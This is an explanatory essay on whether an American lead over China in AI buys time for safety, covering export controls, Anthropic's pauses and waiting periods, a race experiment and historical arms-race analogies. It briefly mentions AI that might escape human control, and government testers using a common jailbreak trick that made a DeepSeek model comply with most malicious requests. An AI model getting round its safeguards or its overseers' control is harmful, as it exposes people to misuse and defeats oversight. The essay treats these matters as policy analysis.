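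Lifland thinks even this would be far too little. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so they think the United States probably needs an agreement with China. People who agree that a lead gives time for safety work can still disagree about how much it helps, depending on how long they think that work will take.

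Bauschard objects that Amodei's case is "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks what the lead is supposed to be in. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more factories and has better robots. A higher test score matters to national security only if it lets one country do something the other can't counter. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would faithfully serve the Chinese state.

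These are fair demands for detail, but they don't affect every version of the argument. Fear of being overtaken can make American developers hurry whether or not a Chinese lead would really bring military dominance. Bauschard's objection matters more for deciding how much danger from rushed AI a country should accept to stay ahead.

### A country can lead while its companies are level

The lead over China belongs to the American industry as a whole. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stopped for six months would therefore probably fall behind its American rivals, even though the United States would still be ahead of China. The companies could use the national lead to slow down only if they did so together.

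Amodei told ChinaTalk that restraint is easier among Western companies than between countries, because the same law can bind all of the companies. He acknowledged in his September essay that some kinds of coordination raise legal difficulties and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

The 1,171 employees who asked the American government in July for tools to pace AI described the same problem. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and it calls for the tools to come from an international effort. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. By September the statement had 1,386 signatures, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had commented that such an effort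 can work only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse.

These people mostly work for companies at or near the frontier, in the leading country, and they don't describe themselves as free to slow down. That counts against the idea that a national lead is enough by itself, but it is compatible with Amodei's full plan, in which the government brings about the slowdown that the lead makes possible.

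### Can chip controls keep China behind?

Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, said that, of the factors the United States can control, access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools matters most to whether China catches up.

China's own chipmakers can't yet make up for the chips it isn't allowed to buy. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimated that the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. Executives at leading Chinese developers also say a shortage of chips is holding them back, and they blame the controls.

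The United States has repeatedly had to revise its limits on chip exports to China. In 2022, officials restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast communication between chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which had slower communication. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic soon noticed ways to train models despite this limit. Officials closed the loophole in 2023. Amodei also wanted a ban on the H20, which is poor for training but good for running models, because training a model to reason involves running it a great deal.

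Smuggling is another problem. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips they can't buy. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This is legal because American export law covers chip sales but not remote use. Amodei was less worried about renting in the short run, because the owner can cut off access at any time, whereas a company that owns a chip can keep training models on it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei now supports three bills to strengthen the chip controls.

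The controls have probably deprived China of a lot of computing power, but four years after they began, the best Chinese models were still only months behind. Anthropic argues that smuggling, rented chips and distillation have kept China close, and that stopping them would let the gap grow. But a follower may need far fewer chips than a leader, because it can see which ideas worked. In that case, better enforcement might stop China from overtaking the United States without pushing it much further back. Anthropic would gain from weaker competitors, so its explanation needs evidence from people who would not. If the gap stayed the same for a year or two after enforcement improved, that would be strong evidence against Anthropic's explanation.

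### Would the leader spend its lead on care?

So far, American leaders have often treated the lead as a reason to keep going. *AI: Between Two Monsters* (Douglas, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, arguing in August 2026 that delaying American models by even a month could endanger the country's leadership. In September, President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins." Someone who thinks like this would be no more willing to slow down with a two-year lead than with a six-month one.

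According to Amodei, the White House's September 2026 Accord on Super Intelligence recommended outside evaluators across the industry. But the Accord set no limit on the speed of development, and in November Amodei was still asking for a law that would limit how quickly companies can use a new model to build the next one. He also wants the law to require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators with the kind of access employees have.

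Critics doubt that Anthropic would follow its own advice if that meant a large sacrifice. According to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai, the company suggested in June 2026 that leading laboratories might slow down or pause together to gain time for alignment research. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down, and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

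In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to his business. Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. He also argues that every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic, which was already winning, and that the company asks governments to require only the testing it already does. The proposals may still be good, since a useful rule can also suit the company that proposes it. But because these proposals suit Anthropic, its support for them is weak evidence of what it would give up for safety.

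Karpf also expects the evaluators to be weak. Bank supervisors have power because the government can punish a bank, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators in and could ask them to leave. Evaluators paid far less than the staff around them may also hope for a job at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron.

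Amodei had named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who thinks METR has too few staff, is not independent enough, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but voluntarily, so the objection about authority still applied. The law Amodei wants would partly answer this objection by requiring every frontier company to admit evaluators.

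Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He said this was starting to happen at Anthropic too, so the company was probably speeding up while he was asking everyone to slow down. The effect on the American lead over China depends on whether Chinese developers are speeding up too. If progress became twice as fast in both countries, a nine-month lead would shrink to four and a half months, because China could cover the same distance in half the time. If progress sped up only in the United States, American developers could return to their old speed without losing any ground. Anthropic says that Chinese developers use American models in their own AI research, so they probably get at least part of the speedup.

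### What six weeks of delay achieved

Anthropic made its biggest sacrifice so far in November 2026, when it postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Amodei said that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no accident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Roger Dearnaley, a reader of the post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from improving its models to safety work.

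Lifland's group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they thought the true figure was slightly higher. Anthropic will start its next model later but with six more weeks of ideas, because its research continues during the delay, and other developers keep working too. Anthropic may therefore lose a good deal of business while hardly changing when the world gets dangerous AI. Gan similarly found that one developer slowing down alone lowers the overall risk only modestly.

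The delay might still make Anthropic's own model safer, an effect that Lifland's estimate doesn't measure. If the company uses the six weeks to stop thieves from copying the weights, it also protects the American lead.

At the same time, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how a waiting period would affect when superintelligence arrives. Lifland's group used the same model to estimate the effect on two earlier milestones.

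| Wait after each new model | AI can do all AI research | AI can do nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

Lifland's figures in the second row are for a wait of 60 to 90 days. The waits have a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even a 60-day wait gains about a third of a year, well short of the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. All the figures come from one model of how AI will speed up its own development, so the agreement between the two groups doesn't make the figures much more reliable.

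In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds the promise of 14 days severely inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After the November essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50. Lifland, by contrast, thinks the 14-day wait would do more than the six-week delay if Anthropic kept it up, and that it gives the company practice in slowing down.

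Anthropic took both steps without a secure lead over its American rivals, so a company doesn't need one to show a little restraint. A longer lead might produce more restraint, but that is still a guess, because no developer has recently had one.

Trying to gain a lead may also do harm by speeding up rivals before anyone can use the lead. In November, Amodei admitted that "being ahead also accelerates the field", although he thinks a leader has more power to make others copy its good practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's effort to build the most powerful AI encourages others to race. Since Amodei accepts that a company can also set an example from second place, Mowshowitz doubts that the extra influence gained by leading justifies accelerating the field.

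### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. It paired 338 participants, and in each round both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised that player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

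The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions. With a maximum of 60%, someone who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum was 60% as when it was 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict how often they chose it. Both results went against the predictions of Fernández Domingos and Han, who had expected people to be more careful when the maximum was higher, and people more willing to take risks in general to choose Unsafe more often.

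The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that players reacted to their rivals. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it too were about 1.8 times as high. For example, a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would become about 65%.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the article's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But this result was barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the calculation. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the estimates suggest that being ahead made them no more careful, and perhaps slightly less. The researchers found these patterns only after their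 predictions had failed, so the patterns should be tested again with new participants.

If the pattern is real, it doesn't show that a lead makes a race safer, because when one of two players is ahead, the other is behind. Suppose both have just chosen Safe and each would have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe if they were level. By the researchers' estimate, a gap of two steps lowers the leader's chance to about 36% and raises the follower's to about 64%. The average is still 50%, so the gap changes which player is more likely to choose Unsafe but not how many Unsafe choices to expect from the two combined.

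Supporters of protecting the American lead can cite the leader's 36% and argue that the leader's caution matters most because it has the most powerful AI. The 64% can instead be used to argue for helping the follower, since people copy a rival's risky choices and a desperate follower may therefore make the leader careless too. The experiment can't show which argument is right, because an Unsafe choice put only the player who made it at risk of a setback, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. The players also couldn't give up, as a real competitor might if it fell hopelessly far behind.

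Anthropic's figures on Chinese developers fit the idea that developers who are behind take more risks. By 2025, only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When American government testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But Chinese developers also have less money, serve different customers and face different laws, so being behind may not be the reason for these differences.

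Leading developers can help their rivals without giving them chips or better models. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. That could make Chinese models safer without reducing the American lead, though Chinese developers would still feel just as far behind.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a mathematical model in which successful strategies spread through a population. When the maximum risk was low, players who always chose Unsafe did best. When it was very high, the best strategy was to start with Safe and then respond to what the rival did. If AI developers behaved this way, a leader's caution could make its rival more careful. But these results assume that players reliably switch to the most successful strategy, and the version of the model that best fitted the participants' choices had much more randomness.

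### How China might respond

Anthropic notes that China began trying to make its own chips years before the export controls, through the Made in China 2025 plan and a national fund for the chip industry. The controls may still have increased the effort. Nvidia argues that every chip it can't sell in China creates demand for Huawei's.

Amodei accepted in the ChinaTalk interview that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years. He thought this hardly mattered, because he expected the decisive period for AI to fall between 2026 and 2030. If he is right, export controls protect the American lead during that period. If powerful AI takes longer to arrive, the controls may have helped to create a rival that no longer needs American chips, and the United States will have lost its main means of slowing China down.

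Bauschard fears a more dangerous response. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AI that matches human abilities, they might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. A larger lead would give American developers more time, but to China it "could look like a closing window". The report doesn't show that Chinese leaders think this way. The danger would probably be greatest if the lead were growing and China saw no way to share in the benefits, which is close to the future Anthropic prefers.

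An agreement could reduce that danger. Anthropic expects talks about safety to go best when the United States is far ahead. In early 2025, Amodei believed Chinese officials had shown little interest when American officials raised the subject, and he thought only very convincing evidence of danger to every country would change their minds. The two governments have since made a little progress. In September 2026, around the time of a state visit, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei praised these steps but wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates.

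Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept an agreement to slow down that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten trade restrictions that would slow China's progress, and to use that threat to get an agreement that limits both countries. They see the lead as something to bargain with, so the United States would have to be willing to give some of it up. Lifland's group proposes an immediate American pause partly to show China that the United States is serious. China might respond by negotiating, or it might use the pause to catch up.

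Each country would also need to know whether the other was cheating. According to Douglas, Amodei thinks any agreement must either be very easy to verify or be so narrow that a violation would not be catastrophic. The incident hotline is narrow enough, because the balance of power would hardly change if China failed to report an accident. But China could also report every accident without slowing down at all.

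## What past weapons races show

Governments argued about leads, secrecy and sharing technology long before AI, and historians know how those arguments turned out. Few people buy weapons for their work, so most of these cases are more useful for understanding how rivals react to each other than for understanding prices and profits. Civilian nuclear power is the exception. From the 1950s, countries with nuclear weapons helped others use nuclear technology in return for promises not to build bombs with it. This is the closest precedent for sharing AI widely while trying to limit its most dangerous uses.

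### The battleship that devalued its own fleet

Britain had the world's strongest navy in the early 1900s, when its commanders learned that the American, Italian and Japanese navies were planning battleships armed almost entirely with heavy guns. *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016), an article in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, describes how Admiral John Fisher decided to build such a ship first. HMS Dreadnought could fire eight heavy guns to one side, twice as many as earlier battleships, and could sustain almost 21 knots when most managed 15 to 18. Britain built it in a single year, 1906, partly by using guns and turrets intended for other ships. The first comparable American ships were not ready until 1910.

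Dreadnought made all older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Critics complained that Fisher had thrown away a large lead in older ships and let Germany start again almost level. But three other navies were planning similar ships, so waiting could have protected that lead for only a few years, and another country would then have had the head start. AI developers often say that if they hold back, someone else will build the same thing. Fisher had better evidence for this than most people who make the argument, because the navy knew of other countries' actual plans.

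Germany's naval challenge to Britain began before Dreadnought. 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*, by the historian Dirk Bönker, traces it to German laws of 1898 and 1900 that aimed at two large warships for every three British ones. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the strategy, hoped such a fleet would force Britain to treat Germany as an equal. After Dreadnought, Germany switched to the new type, building three a year at first and four a year from 1908. In 1909, many in Britain suspected that Germany was secretly building even faster. The British government responded with a massive building programme and new taxes to pay for it.

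By 1914, Britain had 45 of the new ships finished or under construction. Germany had 26, four fewer than its target ratio required. Bönker thinks Britain had won almost as soon as the open race began, because it could raise the money and Germany's political system made new taxes difficult. Well-informed people in both countries saw this at the time, but Tirpitz and his colleagues wouldn't admit it, and Tirpitz was powerful enough to block an agreement with Britain. Shipbuilders in both countries needed the orders, and political parties and popular navy leagues had made the fleets a matter of national pride. In Bönker's view, the naval race did not cause the war, but it left both countries more hostile. Losing it made German leaders fear for their country's place in the world, which contributed to the risks they took in July 1914.

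Historians disagree about how much Britain was racing against Germany. Some argue that France and Russia drove British naval policy, a view that Defence in Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016) rejects. Bönker accepts part of that view, since he thinks British planners worried more about France and Russia until well after 1906. If he is right, Dreadnought was not mainly a move against Germany, although Germany responded to it. The same misunderstanding could easily happen in AI. When one American company releases a model to beat another, the Chinese government may see it as a move against China.

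Dreadnought advanced battleship design by a few years and, for a time, narrowed Britain's lead over Germany. Its effect on how careful the two navies were is harder to trace. Fisher also introduced battlecruisers, which had thinner armour to make them faster, and three British ones blew up at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. But historians put much of the blame on crews who left explosive charges in the open to fire more quickly, a practice that had more to do with battle than with the race to build ships.

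The comparison with AI is weakest when it comes to copying. German engineers could learn what Dreadnought did, but Germany still had to pay for every gun and steel plate, so the country with more money won. AI developers also need expensive machines, but a rival can download a free model that is already finished, or distil a closed model to get some of its capabilities.

### Physicists who tried to keep a secret

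A uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If the split releases enough new neutrons, they can split more nuclei in a chain reaction that releases an enormous amount of energy. In early 1939, just after scientists discovered that uranium could split, very few laboratories could detect these new neutrons. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share their results only with one another.

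Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed Szilard's attempt from letters and interviews. Under the plan, scientists would still send papers to journals, so that the date proved who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts privately. By early April, physicists at Columbia University and at a laboratory in Washington had agreed to hold back their results, and two leading British physicists supported the plan. Even Enrico Fermi, who had first answered Szilard with "Nuts!", had reluctantly accepted a delay.

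Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris, which had reported in March that splitting uranium releases neutrons, refused to keep its results secret. Szilard had written to Joliot-Curie in February, promising to send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy, but weeks passed without one. Fermi had also written, mentioning his own experiments but not secrecy. The French therefore expected competitors to publish first, which might have cost them funding for research on nuclear power. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to an agreement, and a misleading American press release made it seem that important results were already leaking. They also thought a bomb was many years away.

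In April, the French group published an estimate that each split nucleus released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was, and it convinced many physicists that one was possible. It helped prompt scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began to support research on nuclear energy, and it may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union. Without the paper, these governments would probably have joined the race later, but it's hard to say how much later, since the discovery that uranium could split was already public.

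The physicists had more success in 1940, when the war had changed many minds. Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use cheap graphite to slow them. A senior colleague persuaded Fermi not to publish. German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable, and relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. His caution is warranted because the German project also had much less money and staff than the American one.

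In June 1940, two physicists in California published work that was a step towards making plutonium, without realising that it mattered for bombs. The protests that followed helped the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review American papers on fission before publication. Within weeks, it controlled everything journals printed on the subject. The government had left the physicists to organise this themselves. The committee could control publication because nearly all important American physics papers went through a few editors, and because Breit promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date.

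Secrecy could also reveal a weapons program. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. An AI developer that suddenly stops publishing on a promising method could alert its rivals in the same way.

AI researchers would find it harder to copy Breit's committee. They can publish online without an editor, and thousands of people at competing companies know valuable methods. But the physicists' experience suggests that a developer can sometimes protect an important detail even after the general idea is public. The unpublished training methods behind an open-weight model may be like the carbon measurement, because knowing them could save a rival from a long and expensive mistake.

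### Why the Manhattan Project didn't stop

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, mainly because they feared Germany would build one. In late 1944, investigators following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near success. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the project when he learned this, but almost everyone else stayed. The project tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

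By then the government had other reasons to continue the project. The war against Japan was not over, almost $2 billion had been spent, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Many scientists also wanted to see whether the bomb would work. The project no longer had a close competitor, but it did not slow down. This is evidence against the argument that a secure lead makes restraint possible, though a country fighting a world war had stronger reasons to continue than an AI company does in peacetime.

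### Missiles that did not exist

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country was mass-producing such missiles. American intelligence agencies had seen only parts of the Soviet Union, mainly from U-2 spy planes. They estimated that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Politicians began to talk about a "missile gap", and in his 1960 presidential campaign John F. Kennedy promised to close it.

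The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence agencies had reduced their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably lower still, and the missile gap was in the United States' favor.

The United States kept building anyway, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 Polaris missiles on 41 submarines. Some of Kennedy's advisers thought far fewer Minutemen would be enough, but the Air Force wanted several times as many, and Congress would have resisted a small number. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the country had built more than it needed. He explained that planners didn't know what the Soviet Union would build, so they had to prepare for what it might.

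The satellites showed how many missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961 but not how many it would have in 1966, and missiles took years to plan and build. In some of the mathematical models of races, a leader that learns it is far ahead becomes more careful. Kennedy's government learned that it was far ahead but kept building, partly as insurance. In October 1961, it told the world how far behind the Soviet Union was. A year later, Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The imbalance was only one reason for the Cuban deployment and the Soviet buildup, but Khrushchev's bluff had left his country facing a much larger American force than it might have otherwise.

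Accurate information about AI would have the same limits. Benchmarks can show how good a Chinese open-weight model is today, but not how many chips its developer will have in three years. Satellites can find large data centres, as they found launch sites, but they can't show whether the machines inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Khrushchev's exaggerations alarmed the United States, and a developer that exaggerates its progress to impress investors might alarm its rivals in the same way.

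### Reactors in exchange for restraint

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 that countries with nuclear technology help others use it for medicine, farming and electricity. His programme became known as Atoms for Peace. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to promote these uses and check that nobody diverted material to weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, made the exchange more explicit. It recognised five countries as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty confirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

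This bargain was dangerous because much of the equipment can be used for both power and weapons. Fuel for an ordinary power reactor contains about 2–3% uranium-235, the type of uranium that splits most easily, and a bomb typically needs about 90%. The same kind of enrichment machinery can produce either. A reactor also makes plutonium as it runs, and a reprocessing plant can separate that plutonium for new fuel or for a bomb.

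India accepted foreign help for a peaceful nuclear program and used it to build a bomb. Canada supplied a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it and trained Indian scientists. India built its own reprocessing plant between 1958 and 1964 with equipment from America and Europe. In May 1974, it exploded a device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". It had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no inspectors checked the reactor.

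The suppliers could not take back what India had already learned, but they then tightened their terms and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate export rules. From 1978, the United States required most countries that bought its nuclear technology to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, including those it had not supplied. The group adopted the same rule in 1992.

### Did civilian help lead to more bombs?

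The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann thinks India was part of a pattern. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that countries signed from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced military threats. Even training scientists seemed to add to the risk.

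His earlier dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, explains the method. For every country and year, Fuhrmann counted the agreements that had entitled the country to nuclear materials, technology or knowledge. He then estimated how each one changed the rate at which countries without a weapons programme started one, allowing for differences in wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and political systems. Each additional agreement raised the rate by 11%. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, when it is thought to have begun a weapons programme. Eight increases of 11% multiply the rate by about 2.3. (The dissertation adds them instead of compounding them, and so gives an increase of 88%.)

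Other influences were much stronger. Having a long-standing rival raised the rate by 868%, and having enough industry raised it by 325%. The effect of agreements was also somewhat uncertain. In the main calculation it was significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%, but it was significant at the 5% level when Fuhrmann used another list of weapons programmes.

A country that already wants a bomb may sign civilian nuclear agreements to get the technology, in which case the agreements result from its plans. Fuhrmann tested for this by estimating the effects in both directions at once, and still found that agreements made weapons programmes more likely. But the test needs variables that affect how many agreements a country signs without otherwise affecting whether it wants a bomb. The price of oil might qualify, but Fuhrmann also used rivalry with a superpower, which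 is a strong reason to want a bomb whether or not anyone offers civilian help.

Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, reached a different conclusion about nuclear electricity. His *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) compared countries that had an energy programme, meaning a power reactor running or under construction, with countries that did not, from 1954 to 2000. Countries with a programme began to seek nuclear weapons at a rate of 0.51% a year, compared with 0.20% for the others. But richer and more industrial countries are more likely to have reactors and also more able to build bombs. After Miller adjusted for wealth and industry, he found no clear link, and in seven of nine calculations energy programmes were associated with a slightly lower risk.

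These rates are based on very few events. A rate of 0.51% over 780 country-years is about four new weapons programmes. One was Iran's, which began while war had halted work on its power reactor. Leaving Iran out weakened the apparent link considerably, even before Miller allowed for wealth and industry. With so few cases, his calculations could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction.

The same problem affects the whole field. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that governments hide their weapons programmes, so researchers disagree about which countries had one and when. Reclassifying a few countries can reverse a result. Miller's comparison of success rates changes a good deal depending on whether he counts North Korea as having had an energy programme.

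### Help that suppliers could cut off

Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted all kinds of help, including training and small research reactors. Miller counted only power reactors, and more than twenty of the countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power without starting to build one. A country gains knowledge both from training its scientists abroad and from running power reactors, but if it depends on imported reactor fuel for its electricity, it could lose that supply by seeking weapons.

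Miller argues that this dependence restrained several countries. Sweden designed its energy programme partly to make a bomb possible, but came to rely on American technology and fuel, which gave the United States a way to discourage it from building one. When Taiwanese officials discussed American demands about their nuclear programme in 1977, most thought they had to accept, because nuclear plants would soon provide half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea gave up its weapons programme in the same decade after similar threats from the United States and Canada. All three were friendly with the United States, and Taiwan and South Korea also depended on it for protection, so fuel was only part of the pressure.

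Energy programmes also attracted attention. Miller compared countries that were seeking a bomb with and without one.

| Countries seeking a bomb | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired a bomb, from 1954 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American assessments that underestimated their progress | 15% | 52% |
| American assessments that overestimated it | 48% | 15% |
| Years in which they faced American sanctions | 29% | 9% |

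American intelligence was hardly more accurate about countries with energy programmes. It mostly erred in the other direction, overestimating how close they were to a bomb. Suppliers who want to prevent a weapons programme may prefer overestimates, because they lead to earlier action. But the missile gap was also an overestimate, and it helped to produce more than a thousand missiles.

The bargain affected the three measures of a race differently. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, and North Korea is the only one that joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state and later built a bomb. But many countries came closer to being able to build one. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and 15 of them had energy programmes. The treaty did little to slow the leaders,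 whose combined warhead stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s. It did add one kind of care by letting inspectors into civilian sites.

For AI, whether a supplier can withdraw its help seems to matter more than whether sharing is dangerous in general. Open weights are like training nuclear scientists, because the country that receives them can keep using them whatever it does next. Access to a closed model or rented chips is more like reactor fuel, because the supplier can cut it off, though a customer that distils the model keeps some of the model's abilities. If Miller is right about dependence, a country whose hospitals and companies relied on American AI services might hesitate to break an agreement that kept those services available.

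The same dependence gives a government a reason to want its own AI. It also gives the supplier influence only while the supplier is hard to replace. Of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide in 2017, American companies had won export contracts for only four. Miller (2024) thinks the United States has lost some of its ability to use nuclear trade to stop countries from seeking weapons as it has lost its place in the market. Free Chinese models could weaken American influence over users of AI in the same way.

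AI also lacks the clear boundary that made the nuclear bargain possible. Inspectors can measure whether a plant has enriched uranium to 3% or 90%, and most countries can run power stations without getting close to 90%. A more capable AI model is often better at both medical research and cyberattacks. A government that offered useful AI in return for restraint would first have to define what the recipients were giving up, perhaps training runs above a certain size.

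### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. Some of his advisers considered the weapons unreliable and thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. That worry is close to the case against releasing AI models openly, but the United States decided to stop developing the weapons, not just to stop sharing its research.

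The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, and the Soviet Union was among the first to sign. At about the time it was ratifying the convention, the Soviet Union began secretly expanding its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

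In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials suspected a leak from a secret biological weapons programme, but they understood the programme's size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

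The convention made cheating easy because it provided for no inspections. A country that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspections would have been difficult anyway, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, and a dangerous quantity takes up little space. The Soviet Union also had less to lose from cheating than Taiwan had in 1977, because no foreign supplier could shut down its electricity.

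Mistrust gave the Soviet Union a reason to cheat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said he and his colleagues had long believed the Americans were secretly continuing their weapons program too. He changed his mind after visiting former American weapons sites in late 1991. This is one man's account, given after he had changed sides. But if other Soviet officials thought as he did, Nixon's decision could not reassure them, because they had no way to check it. The Soviet Union raced harder even though the United States had one less reason to race.

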